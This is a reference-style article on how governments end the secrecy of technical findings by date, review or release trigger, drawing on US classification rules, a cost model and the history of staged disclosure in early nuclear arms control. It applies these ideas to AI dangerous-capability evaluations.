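# Declassifying Sensitive Technical Findings by Trigger: Arms Control Practice and AI Capability Evaluations

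## How technical findings become secret and how secrecy ends

When a government classifies information, it designates the information as secret and restricts by law who may see it. Declassification is the official decision to remove that restriction. Governments classify many kinds of information, including war plans, diplomatic messages and the names of spies. They also classify technical findings, which are results about how something works or what it can do, such as the amount of uranium a bomb design needs or a weakness in a cipher.

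A government can release a secret finding on a fixed date, at an official's discretion, or when an event it named in advance (a release trigger) occurs. Release triggers have a long history in nuclear arms control and are a possible model for handling what governments and AI companies learn when they test AI models for dangerous abilities. Most of the rules described here are American, because the United States has publicly documented its secrecy system more fully than other nuclear-armed states.

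### What classification does

Most American secrets are classified under a presidential order, the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). An official may classify information only if its unauthorised disclosure "reasonably could be expected to result in damage" to national security, and only if the official can identify or describe that damage. The information must also belong to the government or be under its control, and fall into one of eight categories, which include the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems, and scientific or technological matters relating to national security. It is classified as Confidential if disclosure could be expected to cause damage, Secret if the damage would be serious, and Top Secret if it would be exceptionally grave.

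The order also requires officials who have significant doubt about the need for secrecy to leave the information unclassified. It prohibits classifying information to hide a violation of law or to spare an agency embarrassment, and it prohibits classifying basic scientific research with no clear relation to national security. People who disclose classified information without authority risk losing their jobs or their access to secrets. Some disclosures are also crimes under separate statutes, which the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526* sets out.

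An official who classifies a finding predicts that its release would do harm, and that prediction can be sound at the time but out of date ten years later. The Obama administration's order requires agencies to declassify information as soon as it no longer meets the standard for classification, but someone has to notice when that happens, and agencies have spent little on checking. The Congressional Research Service reported that the classification system cost an estimated $8.8 billion in the 2009 fiscal year, excluding the main intelligence agencies. About $44.7 million of that, or half of one per cent, went on declassification. The backlog of classified records at least 25 years old came to more than 400 million pages.

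The last government-wide counts of classification decisions are from 2017, according to *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, a September 2026 article from the Knight First Amendment Institute. That year officials made 58,501 original decisions, in which someone judged for the first time that information should be secret. They also made 49 million derivative decisions, in which someone copied, summarised or otherwise reused information that was already secret and carried the marking over. That is more than 800 derivative decisions for each original one. The oversight office then stopped publishing the totals because the agencies' data were so poor, so the ratio is only a rough guide. It still suggests that the original decision matters a great deal, because later documents that reuse the information inherit the first official's decision about how long it should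 stay secret.

### Why secrecy buys time

A government rarely expects to keep a weapon's workings from a capable rival forever, so it aims to delay the rival. Quist calls this delay "lead time" in *Security Classification of Information*, a treatise on the American system. A country that develops a new weapon wants to surprise its enemy with the first use and to stop the enemy from preparing countermeasures or building a copy. If the enemy has to do the research itself, the copy arrives later, and by then the first country may have a better weapon.

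Quist states that this argument holds only if the first developer keeps improving. Otherwise, secrecy only delays the day when the other side catches up. Secrecy may also fail early. During the Second World War, Germany developed a torpedo that homed in on the sound of a ship's propellers. In Quist's account, the Allies learned of the torpedo beforehand and had countermeasures in place when the Germans first used it, so Germany lost the advantage of surprise even though the weapon worked as designed.

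Secrecy can also outlast its usefulness. From 1943 the US Army worked on breaking a Soviet code in a project called Venona, and the government did not make the success public until about 1995. According to Quist, Soviet spies had discovered it about 45 years earlier. The government may have had other reasons to stay silent in those decades, but its silence no longer kept the news from Moscow.

### Technical findings and operational secrets

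A convoy's route is the standard example of an operational secret. The route is valuable to an enemy submarine the day before the ships sail and worthless once they have docked. Quist observes that governments usually classify information about military operations for only a limited time, because after an operation the enemy knows most of what mattered. Such secrets expire by themselves. They are also arbitrary, because a commander chose the route and could have chosen another. An enemy therefore cannot work out the route in a laboratory and has to steal the plan, intercept a message or see the ships.

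A technical finding is a fact about the world that the government holding it cannot change. If a certain arrangement of metal and explosive produces a nuclear explosion in New Mexico, it will do so anywhere. A rival with good scientists and enough money can therefore make the same finding without a spy or a leak. If that happens, the secrecy may become pointless without the original government knowing.

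A technical finding also has no built-in expiry, unlike a convoy's route, which stops being sensitive once the convoy arrives. Weapons technology is usually expected to lose its sensitivity as better weapons replace it. Quist gives the example of the rifle, where the secrets of the muzzle-loader mattered less than those of the breech-loader, and so on up to the machine gun. Quist makes an exception of nuclear weapons. A crude bomb that fills a truck would serve a terrorist group's purposes about as well as a compact modern warhead, so old methods, above all those for producing highly enriched uranium, stay dangerous long after the leading powers have abandoned them. This is a strong reason for caution about rules that release findings simply because they are old. It is much weaker for findings whose danger depends on a race between advanced militaries, where an out-of-date design loses its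 value.

Real cases often involve both kinds of secret. In 1921 five naval powers met to negotiate limits on their fleets. American codebreakers could read Japan's diplomatic messages, so the American delegates knew the smallest navy Japan would accept and only had to wait for the Japanese delegates to agree to it. Japan's minimum was an operational secret, and it lost its value when the negotiations ended. The discovery that the Japanese code could be broken was a technical finding, and it stayed useful for as long as Japan kept using codes of that kind. Herbert Yardley, who had led the codebreaking, disclosed it in a book in 1931. Quist records that relations with Japan suffered, and in 1933 Congress made such disclosures a crime.

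### The two American systems

The United States classifies information under two separate legal authorities. The larger system covers national security information, and presidents run it by executive order. The Congressional Research Service counts twenty such orders between 1940 and 2009, many of which replaced an earlier president's rules. The Knight First Amendment Institute objects that this system leaves secrecy to the executive branch's discretion and gives Congress and the courts too few chances to intervene. A president can also revoke a predecessor's orders, which makes any promise of release under them less dependable.

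The smaller system, which Congress created in the Atomic Energy Act, covers nuclear information. Its central category is Restricted Data. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018) defines this as all data about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), or the use of such material to produce energy, except data that officials have declassified or moved to another category.

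The two systems have opposite starting points. Under the executive order, information is open until an official classifies it. New information that fits the definition of Restricted Data is presumptively secret until the Department of Energy's classification office has ruled on it. The office must consider whether knowledgeable people already know the information, whether it would help someone develop countermeasures against American weapons, whether it would significantly assist a potential adversary or a terrorist in making a nuclear weapon, and whether publication would benefit the public. If significant doubt about the need for secrecy remains, the office must not classify the information.

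The Code of Federal Regulations also gives officials presumptions to start from. Detailed designs of nuclear explosives are presumed secret, even for retired weapons, and so are the weaknesses of American weapons. Basic science is presumed open, as are the date, place and approximate yield of an American nuclear test. One test can therefore produce both open and secret findings. The public may learn that it took place and that the yield was under 20 kilotons, but not how the device worked.

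The executive order covers only information that the government owns, controls or has had someone produce for it, but the Energy Department may also classify nuclear information that a private person generated without a government contract. Only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can do this, and only in writing. The department must then publicly announce the classification, though it need not reveal any details.

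### How secrecy ends

A secret can come to an end in five ways:

- **Date:** secrecy ends on a day that an official fixed when classifying the information.
- **Event:** secrecy ends when something happens that the official specified beforehand.
- **Review:** officials re-examine the secret and release it if they find that the case for secrecy has lapsed.
- **Request:** someone asks for a document, and the agency has to check whether it still qualifies for protection.
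- **Leak:** the information gets out without permission, which may end the secrecy in fact but does not end it in law.

A date or event can trigger the automatic release of national security information, but never of Restricted Data. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, an authorised person must take positive action each time, and the department must review its classification guides at least every five years to see which topics still need protection. The legal test for release, in the U.S. Code's *Control of Information*, is whether officials can publish the data "without undue risk to the common defense and security". The release of the most dangerous technical findings in the American system, which are also the ones closest to arms control, therefore depends entirely on somebody's judgement at the time.

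### The disclosure problem in arms control

Under an arms control agreement, states have to reveal things they would normally hide. Suppose two countries agree to dismantle some of their nuclear warheads. An inspector can check whether a sealed container holds a real warhead by measuring the radiation coming from it, but a sufficiently detailed measurement also reveals part of the design. The other country might use the data to look for weaknesses, and a third country without nuclear weapons might use it, if it obtained it, to build one sooner. But if the owner refuses all measurement, the inspector has only the owner's word, and an agreement that rests on each side's word is unlikely to survive the first serious suspicion. Some disclosure is therefore necessary, but it is difficult to decide how much, to whom, and after what assurances.

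The Atomic Energy Act makes it U.S. policy not to exchange Restricted Data with other nations, apart from certain authorised cooperation, until effective and enforceable international safeguards exist against the destructive use of atomic energy. But the same section also commits the government to permit and encourage the spread of scientific and technical information, on the ground that science and industry cannot progress without open criticism.

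### Dangerous capability evaluations

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can give substantial help with serious harm, such as weapons development or a cyberattack. In a harmless example, testers plant a known flaw in the software of a practice computer with no internet connection and put a text file behind it. They then count how often the model finds the flaw and reads the file. The test produces a success rate and a record of the steps the model took.

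Both are technical findings about what a system can do, and an outsider with access to the same model can often run a similar test and get a similar answer. If the task is dangerous, publication has the same double effect as in arms control. Governments, customers and network defenders learn what they are facing and can check whether a developer's assurances are true. Would-be attackers learn which model to use and perhaps which approach got furthest. The balance between these effects depends more on whether the flaw still exists, whether attackers already know of it and whether defenders have had a chance to prepare, and much less on the date of the test.

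Private companies often hold such findings, but a company that withholds its own test results is not classifying them in the legal sense, so the executive order's limits on how long secrecy may last do not bind it. Governments have also begun to hold secrets of this kind. *Trump order sets AI security benchmarks* (Mullick, 2026) reported in June that President Trump had signed an order creating classified benchmarks, or standard tests, for advanced AI models. If officials classify those tests and their results as national security information, they will have to decide at the outset when the secrecy should end.

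## What a release trigger is and how it compares with a date

A release trigger is a condition, stated in advance, that ends or loosens the secrecy of a finding when it is met. The term in American rules is an "event" for declassification. Quist gives the example of a shipment of nuclear material, whose route and departure time are secret while it is on the road. That secrecy can usually end once the recipient has the material. The official who classifies the route does not need to know which day that will be.

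A trigger and a fixed date (a date rule) both release a finding without a new decision, and both depend on a prediction. An official who sets a date predicts when the danger will have passed, while one who sets a trigger predicts what will make it pass.

### The parts of a trigger

Quist suggests officials could mark some information about a new weapon "declassify after deployment", because a rival can usually observe a weapon once it is in service. That marking leaves much unspecified. Suppose an air force has classified the range of a new missile and plans to release that figure on deployment. A complete trigger would specify seven things.

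| Part | Meaning | Missile example |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | The information that the trigger covers | The missile's maximum range, but not its engine design |
| Condition | What has to happen | A squadron has its first missiles and is ready to fire them |
| Observer | Whoever can see that it has happened | The squadron's commander, and perhaps foreign satellites |
| Adjudicator | Whoever has the authority to say that the trigger has fired | The official who classified the range |
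| Release | What comes out, and who receives it | The range to the public, the test data to allies only |
| Backstop date | The latest day on which secrecy ends, or needs a fresh justification, if the trigger has not fired | Ten years after classification |
| Override | Any power to delay or cancel the release | An official may extend the secrecy before deployment |

The person who observes a trigger event is often not the person who decides whether it has occurred. A foreign government might learn from a satellite photograph that the missiles have arrived, while the air force's archivists still treat the range as secret because nobody has told them about the arrival. American regulations make release automatic once the event occurs, but people who hold copies still have to learn that it has occurred.

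Declassifying a document is also different from publishing it. Under the Obama administration's order, an agency that declassifies a document after someone asks for a review must release it, unless another law permits the agency to withhold it. If nobody asks, a declassified document may stay unread in the agency's files. A trigger meant to inform the public therefore has to require publication as well as declassification.

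The backstop date matters because some events never happen. If the air force cancels the missile, a trigger without a backstop would keep the range secret permanently. The Information Security Oversight Office, which supervises the American classification system, lists a January 2018 notice on this point in its *Classified National Security Information (CNSI) Guidance*. The notice covers using an event together with a date, which must not extend secrecy beyond the period already approved. It was still listed as current in the office's *ISOO Notices* in late 2026.

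A backstop also helps writers set the release date of a new document that draws on several secret sources, because the new document takes the latest release date among them. In an example from the Information Security Oversight Office's training booklet *Marking Classified National Security Information* (2010), the sources are due for release in 2026, 2040 and 2042, so the new document stays secret until 2042. If one source had been marked only "after deployment", the new document's writer could not have known whether that would come before or after 2042.

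### What happens if nobody acts

A release trigger, like a date rule, declassifies a finding when the event occurs or the date arrives, even if officials do nothing. Under periodic review, the finding stays secret unless officials act, because the schedule only sets when they will reconsider it. An event can also start a review, as when an agency promises to reconsider a secret after a treaty enters into force. That promise is weaker than a release trigger because officials may reconsider the secret and keep it classified.

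Discretionary release happens only if someone acts, and it can release a finding that is still dangerous. The Obama administration's order allows this in exceptional cases, when an agency head or senior official decides that the public interest in disclosure outweighs the damage to national security. The order gives no one a right to force that decision in court. A trigger, by contrast, is normally meant to release a finding once disclosure would do little damage, and the official who writes it gives up some freedom to reconsider.

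A leak does not legally declassify a document, so officials must keep protecting it even after a newspaper has printed an identical copy. A government could write a trigger in advance that declassifies a document once it has been publicly disclosed, including by a leak.

### The American rule, step by step

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Duration of classification*, which is section 2001.12 of title 32, sets out how an official chooses the length of a new secret. The official works through three steps in order:

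1. Try to find a date or event less than ten years away that coincides with the end of the information's sensitivity.
2. Failing that, ordinarily set a date ten years from the decision.
3. If ten years will not do, set a date up to 25 years from the decision.

Only the first step mentions an event, so an official who expects the decisive event in about fifteen years has to guess a date for it instead. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Original classification*, a companion section on markings, adds that events "must be reasonably definite and foreseeable" and gives "Completion of Operation" as an example. That wording seems to exclude a condition such as "when relations with Russia improve", because two honest officials could disagree for years about whether it had happened.

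The classification ends automatically when the date or event arrives, unless an official with authority over the information extends it first. The official can extend it to at most 25 years from the document's origin, and has to confirm that the information still meets the standard for classification and make reasonable attempts to notify everyone known to hold it.

Restoring secrecy after a release is harder than extending it beforehand. Under the Obama administration's order, an agency that wants to restore secrecy after a date or event has passed must do so document by document, with its head, deputy head or senior security official taking part or directing the work. If the public already has the information, the agency head must approve the decision in writing, and the agency must be able to recover the information without drawing undue attention to it. An official who sees an unwelcome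 event approaching therefore has good reason to extend the secrecy first. American triggers work when officials neglect a finding, but they do little to stop a holder (the government, company or laboratory that keeps the finding secret) who wants to keep it secret.

The three steps do not apply to key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction. The Code of Federal Regulations allows officials to keep these concepts secret for up to 75 years under the marking "50X2-WMD", which requires neither a date nor an event. Restricted Data is not released automatically either, so the American system has release triggers for many ordinary military secrets but not for its most dangerous technical findings.

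Classified records of permanent historical value are automatically declassified at the end of the year in which they turn 25, even if no one has reviewed them. The Information Security Oversight Office's *ISOO Notice 2026-04* (2026) restated this rule in August. An agency may ask an interagency appeals panel to exempt specific information, for example because it would help someone build a weapon of mass destruction. The Obama administration's order then requires the agency to propose either a specific date or a "specific and independently verifiable event" for eventual release. *ISOO Notice 2025-01* (2025) repeats this wording. For new secrets, the order requires only a specific date or event, so the event doesn't have to be independently verifiable unless an agency wants to keep information classified for more than 25 years.

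Practice favors dates more than the order does. According to the National Archives' *Exemptions from Automatic Declassification*, the guides in which agencies list their exempt information must include a fixed date for future declassification. When an agency asks to delay release of a whole series of files, the National Archives will accept a clear and reasonable event instead of a date, but the event must occur within 50 years of the records' origin.

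### Why technical findings usually get review

In Quist's examples, the government that holds the secret arranges the event that triggers its release, which may be a shipment arriving, an operation ending or a weapon entering service. That government knows roughly when the event will happen and will certainly notice it. It may still withhold some information afterward, because old shipping records could reveal a pattern in the routes and old war plans could show how the planners think.

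A technical finding may instead lose its value when a rival reaches the same result, and the government holding the secret cannot schedule that event. Quist notes that some conventional weapon technologies become obsolete in about five years, while some nuclear information has stayed secret for more than forty. Officials can rarely estimate when a rival will match a technical finding, so they usually put no release instruction on it and re-examine it periodically.

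Experts have disagreed widely about how long such secrets last. In 1970, a Defense Science Board task force advising the Pentagon thought classified information was unlikely to stay secure for five years and that one year was more realistic. Vannevar Bush, who ran American military research in the Second World War, had earlier called that sort of claim contrary to the facts. According to Quist, Bush cited a method of detecting submarines that the United States spent years developing and kept secret to great advantage in the war.

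The history of date rules also gives little reason to trust forecasts. President Kennedy's 1961 order released one group of secrets automatically after 12 years but exempted others. A 1978 order set a general limit of six years, with exceptions up to 20 for most information, and a 1982 order dropped the fixed limits as artificial. In 1974 testimony that Quist cites, the former Pentagon research director John Foster said the automatic schedules had disappointed because programme managers kept material out of them. The managers had too few competent staff to judge what still needed protection.

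President Clinton tried again in 1995, with an order meant to release huge numbers of records dating back to the Second World War. Later presidents postponed the deadlines and added grounds for exemption, and relatively few high-level records came out, according to David's article in *American Archivist*, *Can We Finally See Those Records?* Presidents and agencies have moved inconvenient release dates, so a date's advantage in certainty over an event is smaller than it looks.

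Many release dates are guesses about when an event will happen. Quist describes the notices that the Energy Department sends when it has mistakenly issued a secret document as unclassified. Each notice is secret because it points to the document, and officials usually mark it for release after two years, when they assume every copy will have been corrected or destroyed. If they doubt this, they set no date. A trigger would release the notice once the last copy had been corrected or destroyed.

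A trigger need not fail because a rival's progress is unpredictable. An official setting a trigger has to name an event and be able to recognise it later, but doesn't have to forecast the day, as they would when setting a date. Quist quotes a 1980 article on British defence procurement in which E. Hill wrote that the sensitivity of military equipment declines "in relation to events, the timing of which usually cannot be predicted". If Hill was right, unpredictable timing is a good argument against a date and a reason to consider a trigger.

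The stronger objection is that officials may not be able to tell when the trigger event has happened. If the trigger is a rival's discovery of how to build a weapon, the rival will probably classify that discovery. Periodic review handles this problem better than a trigger does, because reviewers can consider evidence that is too weak to show that any stated event took place.

### A model of the choice

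The following model illustrates how reliable a trigger must be to work better than a date. The model is this reference's own, and its numbers are invented. Suppose a finding stops being sensitive at some unknown time, after m years on average. If the holder releases it too early, the harm is h for each year it remains sensitive after release. If the holder releases it too late, the harm from needless secrecy is c for each year of delay.

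Weighing harm against cost in this way is common among people who classify information, although the orders have not always required it. *Information-Disclosure Risks and Benefits*, a chapter of Quist's treatise hosted on the Federation of American Scientists' website, gives a rough dollar estimate of the harm in one case. The United States spent about $10 million developing a warhead against hardened structures. According to a 1977 estimate, a rival that knew the American approach could have developed one for about $2 million.

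The best date comes from considering a short postponement. Waiting a little longer saves h if the finding is still sensitive and wastes c if it is not. Postponement is worth it until the two balance, which gives the best date d:

P(sensitivity has ended by d) = h / (h + c)

If early release is four times as harmful per year as needless secrecy, then h = 4 and c = 1, and the holder should wait until there is an 80 per cent chance that the danger has passed. Converting that into years requires a probability distribution for how long the danger lasts. The simplest is the exponential, in which the chance that the danger ends in the coming year is the same however long it has already lasted. The best wait is then m × ln(1 + h/c), where m is the average duration of the danger. If m is 8 years, the best wait is 12.9 years.

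The expected loss from this date is also 12.9, measured in years of needless secrecy, and no other date has a lower one. About half of the loss (6.4) comes from cases where the finding is still dangerous at release, and the rest (6.5) from cases where it has been harmless for some time.

If a trigger that fires when sensitivity ends replaces the date, and officials notice two years late, the loss is 2. A misfire is a release that happens because someone wrongly judged that the trigger had fired, or because it fired while the finding was still dangerous. If a misfire happens at the start, the finding is out for an average of eight sensitive years, and the loss is 32. If the probability of such a misfire is p, the expected loss is 32p + 2(1 − p). This is lower than the date's expected loss of 12.9 as long as p is less than about 36 per cent.

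Surprisingly, a trigger that goes wrong a third of the time could still work better than the best possible date. But the result depends heavily on how harmful early release is. The next table keeps the average at eight years, the delay at two years and the harm from needless secrecy at one.

| Harm per year of early release (h) | Best date, in years | Expected cost of the best date | Cost of a misfire at the outset | Misfire rate at which trigger and date are equal |
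|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12.9 | 12.9 | 32 | 36% |
| 20 | 24.4 | 24.4 | 160 | 14% |
| 100 | 36.9 | 36.9 | 800 | 4% |

For a very dangerous finding, even a small risk that a trigger will misfire makes a late date the better choice. This gives some support to the American practice of not tying the release of weapon design concepts to events, although a 75-year limit may be much too long or too short for any particular concept.

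The trigger's advantage also disappears when timing is predictable. Suppose the official knows that sensitivity will end between six and ten years from now, with every moment equally likely. The average is still eight years. If h = 4 again, the best release date is 9.2 years from now. Its expected loss is only 1.6, less than the loss from a perfectly reliable trigger that officials notice two years late.

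A backstop date that comes too soon can remove much of a trigger's benefit. In the exponential case, there is a 29 per cent chance that the finding is still sensitive after ten years. Forcing release then raises the expected loss from a trigger that never misfires from 2 to 10.5. With a 25-year backstop, the expected loss is 3.3. The longer backstop still protects against neglect. If officials never notice that the event has happened, the expected loss is 18.8 with the 25-year backstop, but without any backstop it grows for as long as the event goes unnoticed. A short backstop makes more sense if it only requires the holder to justify the secrecy again.

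The model leaves out several things that could change the answer:

- Nobody knows h, c or m with any precision, and the people who estimate them usually work for the holder.
- Harm may not build up year by year. One terrorist group with one recipe could do most of the damage at once, and no later decision could undo it.
- Secrets leak. Quist estimates that the chance of a leak reaching an adversary rises at least in proportion to the number of people who know the secret, so a long wait may buy less protection than the model assumes.
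- The holder could release part of a finding, or release it to a few people first.
- The model compares a trigger with a date only. A well-staffed periodic review might beat both, at a price in salaries that the model does not count.

A holder may also try to stop a trigger from firing, and a rival may stage false evidence to make it fire early. The misfire rate therefore depends partly on how the trigger is written and who has an interest in it, so officials could not simply look it up from past cases.

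### Three hard cases

Some conditions fit the definition of a trigger but would do little of a trigger's work.

**The holder can prevent the condition.** The Obama administration's order contains a release trigger for technical findings, with the condition written in advance. Information about foreign nuclear programmes that has been removed from the Restricted Data category is declassified when comparable information about the American programme is, unless the Secretary of Energy determines otherwise. But the American government decides whether to declassify its own information, so it can delay the event indefinitely with almost no harm to itself.

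In the missile example, by contrast, an air force could keep the range secret by never deploying the missile, but it would lose the use of an expensive weapon. It is therefore tolerable for the holder to control the condition when it has a strong independent reason to let the event happen. When it has no such reason, outsiders should give the trigger little weight unless it includes a backstop date.

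**The wording reveals the secret.** Suppose a government promises to release a finding "when the navy has replaced its current cipher". Every rival then learns that the current cipher has a weakness. Knowing that something is possible can be very valuable, and FAS counts as classifiable the fact that an atomic bomb will work, and even the fact that a government is interested in some field of research.

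The Obama administration's order deals with this problem by letting officials leave the release instruction off a document if the instruction would reveal further secrets. The problem is smaller for a stamp on a secret document than for a promise to the public, because the document's readers mostly know the secret already. A holder can use vaguer wording, such as "when the navy completes its equipment programme", but the vaguer the condition, the easier it is to argue later that it has not been met. A trigger known only to insiders still satisfies the definition and can bind officials who respect it, but outsiders cannot rely on it because they do not know it exists.

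Some release triggers are conditions that only insiders can observe. "Completion of Operation", the model marking in the Code of Federal Regulations, is one example when the operation is covert, because only the people who ran it know that it is over and others may be unaware that it ever began. The marking is definite and foreseeable, as the regulation requires, but it would probably fail the stricter demand for an independently verifiable event.

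Such a condition can still be a matter of fact. An operation leaves orders, payments and reports, and an inspector with the right clearance could check them and find that the agency was wrong. But if the condition is "when the agency concludes that the danger has passed", an inspector could establish only whether the agency had reached that conclusion, which it is free to do whenever it likes. Agencies already have a duty to declassify information that no longer needs protection, so this condition adds nothing to that duty, and in practice the agency still decides when to release the finding.

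## Release in stages as international control takes hold

The oldest release trigger in nuclear arms control is the existence of effective safeguards. It dates from 15 November 1945, when President Truman read reporters a declaration he had signed with the prime ministers of Britain and Canada, Clement Attlee and Mackenzie King. The three leaders offered to exchange basic science with any nation that would do the same (Truman Library, 1945). They also offered to share detailed information on the industrial uses of atomic energy with other United Nations members, but only once "effective enforceable safeguards" against destructive use could be devised.

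The leaders reasoned that industry and bomb-makers would need largely the same methods, so a government could not easily release the industrial methods and withhold the military ones. But they also said that no system of safeguards could by itself guarantee that a nation bent on aggression would not make atomic weapons. They did not say how reliable safeguards had to be to count as "effective".

### The 1946 Act

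The US Congress put the promise into law the next year in its *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946), which states the condition twice, in different words. The opening statement of purposes provides for sharing industrial information as soon as effective and enforceable safeguards "can be devised". Section 10, which controls information, is stricter. It bars any exchange with other nations about industrial uses "until Congress declares by joint resolution" that such safeguards "have been established". Establishing safeguards requires not only a plan but also inspectors at work and governments that let them in.

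Congress would therefore have decided whether the condition had been met, and a joint resolution normally needs the president's signature as well. The resolution would only have lifted a prohibition, without requiring anyone to release anything. The new Atomic Energy Commission, which held the secrets, would still have had to control them in the interest of national defence. The condition also covered only industrial information, so no event was set to trigger the release of a bomb's design.

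Under Section 8, any later treaty approved by the Senate, or international agreement approved by Congress, took priority over conflicting parts of the Act. A control treaty with its own disclosure timetable could therefore presumably have overridden the bar without a separate declaration.

The bar applied to allies too. Britain had been the junior partner in the wartime bomb project, and Attlee feared that the bill would cut it off. According to Truman's account in Papers Past's *Control of Atomic Weapons*, Britain's position was that until United Nations control became effective, it should receive either atomic weapons or the data to start making its own. The committee that handled such questions for the two governments deadlocked in April 1946. Three weeks later, *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of State (Acheson) to President Truman* (Acheson, 1946) passed on a Canadian letter about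 what the three leaders had meant by "full and effective cooperation". Britain saw the absence of international control as a reason to share with an ally in the meantime, but Congress did not want to share with anyone until that control existed.

### What the talks needed to know

The 1945 declaration put safeguards first and disclosure of industrial methods second. Early in 1946, a board of consultants to the State Department, chaired by David Lilienthal and including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, concluded that this order could not be followed strictly. In Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the board proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority take over the world's uranium and every plant that could make bomb material. Other governments could not judge this plan without facts that the United States was keeping secret, so some disclosure had to come before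 any control existed.

The consultants proposed to release information in roughly this order:

| When | What the United States would disclose | Why then |
|---|---|---|
| Early meetings of the UN commission | Theoretical and descriptive facts, mostly about peaceful uses, with almost no practical know-how | Delegates had to weigh the safeguards against alternatives and see that nothing relevant was missing |
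| The Authority starts work in a field, beginning with raw materials | Everything bearing on that field, practical as well as theoretical | The Authority could not control what it did not understand |
| Later stages | Weapons technology, for example, once the Authority took up research on atomic explosives | It had no earlier use for the information |

The Authority also had to receive information somewhat ahead of each task, because it would need time to plan a reactor before building one. Each release would therefore depend on what the Authority needed for its next job, which is easier to establish than whether the world has become safe. By agreeing on the sequence, the nations would also set a minimum rate of disclosure. The consultants warned that a "too cautious release" might prevent the Authority from ever starting work, since it had to master the technology to police it.

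They admitted that a government acting in bad faith could use the first disclosures to speed up its own bomb programme, though they could not say whether it would gain a year or so or nothing significant. They thought the risk acceptable partly because a committee of Manhattan Project scientists under Richard Tolman already wanted to release all of this information, at once or eventually, even without international control. The United States would also keep its plants, stockpiles and experienced staff during the early stages, so if the plan collapsed, it would have given away some knowledge but would still be well ahead in everything else needed to make a bomb.

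### Baruch's changes and the Soviet answer

Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Truman had made the American representative, presented a revised plan to the UN commission on 14 June 1946. He kept the stages, saying that the United States would yield national control of its atomic activities "to the extent required by each stage" (quoted in SIPRI's *Verification*). But he changed what the stages would require of each side. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) reports that Baruch wanted swift punishment for violators, with no Security Council veto to protect them, and a survey of Soviet resources as a first step. The Soviet Union would have had to reveal secret information before the United States gave up much. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the Americans could have abandoned the process partway through with little loss.

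Senator Tom Connally later described the American sequence to the United Nations, as recorded in a parliamentary paper held by the National Library of New Zealand. Nations would first agree on a control system, put it into operation and set punishments for breaking the rules. Then bomb production would stop, existing bombs would be disposed of, and the Authority would receive full information on producing atomic energy, the most valuable information in the sequence.

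Five days after Baruch, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed almost the reverse order. As Zaidi and Dafoe summarise the proposal, a treaty would ban atomic weapons, and states would destroy any they had within three months of its entry into force. Only the United States had any at the time. One committee would organise the exchange of atomic information, another would ensure compliance, and the Security Council veto would remain. Zaidi and Dafoe report that historians think the Soviet Union did not expect the United States to accept and made the offer for propaganda, and perhaps to learn more about the American programme.

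The commission voted on Baruch's plan in December 1946. Ten members were in favour, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which in practice ended the plan. The argument over sequence went on for years. In a later United Nations debate, a speaker described working out a control system as "the second stage in the USSR plan", to follow a decision to prohibit the weapons. According to a US government chronology in the document archive of ICAAD, a non-governmental organisation, Moscow gave some ground in January 1952. It proposed that the ban and strict international control take effect at the same time, but inspectors could not interfere in any state's domestic affairs.

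American officials had also considered looser stages. The State Department's December 1945 plan, which Zaidi and Dafoe name after its drafters, Benjamin Cohen and Leo Pasvolsky, allowed work on one stage to begin before the previous stage was complete. A dispute over one stage would not necessarily have stopped work on the others, but the holder of the information would have had less assurance before disclosing more.

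### The 1952 proposal

By 1951 the Soviet Union had the bomb, and the American approach had changed. An earlier proposal for a census of armaments had left out atomic weapons, according to a State Department paper. *Memorandum by the Assistant Secretary of State for United Nations Affairs (Hickerson)* gave the Secretary of State an outline, drafted jointly by British and American officials, that included them. Governments would disclose their forces and weapons in stages, inspectors would check each declaration, and the next stage would begin "when, and only when" the earlier ones were satisfactorily complete. The early stages would cover troop numbers and conventional weapons, but the United States would eventually have to disclose its atomic weapons.

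An interdepartmental group then drafted the stages for atomic weapons and sent them to the Atomic Energy Commission. In its reply, *The United States Atomic Energy Commission to the Assistant Secretary of State* (1952), the Commission asked the State Department to split the fourth stage in two. The new fourth stage would cover the design, operation and past output of the plants that fabricated atomic weapons, and a new fifth stage would cover the location, number and type of the weapons themselves. The Commission also felt "very strongly" that there was a "compelling need" for complete agreement on an effective plan of international control before the third, fourth or fifth stage began.

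That second request changed the purpose of the early stages. In Hickerson's outline, disclosure was a first step towards disarmament, and each stage had to wait only for the ones before it. Under the Commission's condition, the third stage would also have had to wait for a full settlement on atomic energy, which the two sides had failed to reach in more than five years of talks. The first two stages could have gone ahead, but the most sensitive information would have remained subject to the 1946 condition.

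The United States submitted its proposals to the UN Disarmament Commission on 5 April 1952, as document DC/C.2/1. The plan had five stages, the same number that the Atomic Energy Commission's split would have produced. The State Department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952) record that the French delegation wanted only three. The British had suggested eight, but one American official doubted they were serious and thought they mainly wanted a more gradual advance.

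The Soviet Union had already made clear that it would not agree to progressive disclosure and verification, as a January State Department report noted. In a United Nations debate, the Ukrainian delegate complained that the new commission's mandate focused on disclosing information instead of reducing arms and banning weapons of mass destruction. In May, the State Department's Paul Nitze insisted that the offer was serious, because the government would have to live with it for a long time. Moscow rejected the American-sponsored proposals in August, according to ICAAD's chronology. By the end of the year, Meyers was telling colleagues in *Status Report on the Work of the Disarmament Commission* that disarmament work returned "little but propaganda benefits", although these were large enough to justify continuing. The first stage never began, so nobody learned whether the United States would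 have carried out the last one.

### How exceptions took the trigger's place

Congress never declared that effective safeguards existed. American commanders wanted to plan with allies who were not allowed to know what the weapons could do. A policy the National Security Council adopted in 1953, printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1952–1954, National Security Affairs*, called for new legislation on disclosure to allies. The United States would still withhold detailed information on weapon design, stockpile size, its total atomic capability and most details of deployment.

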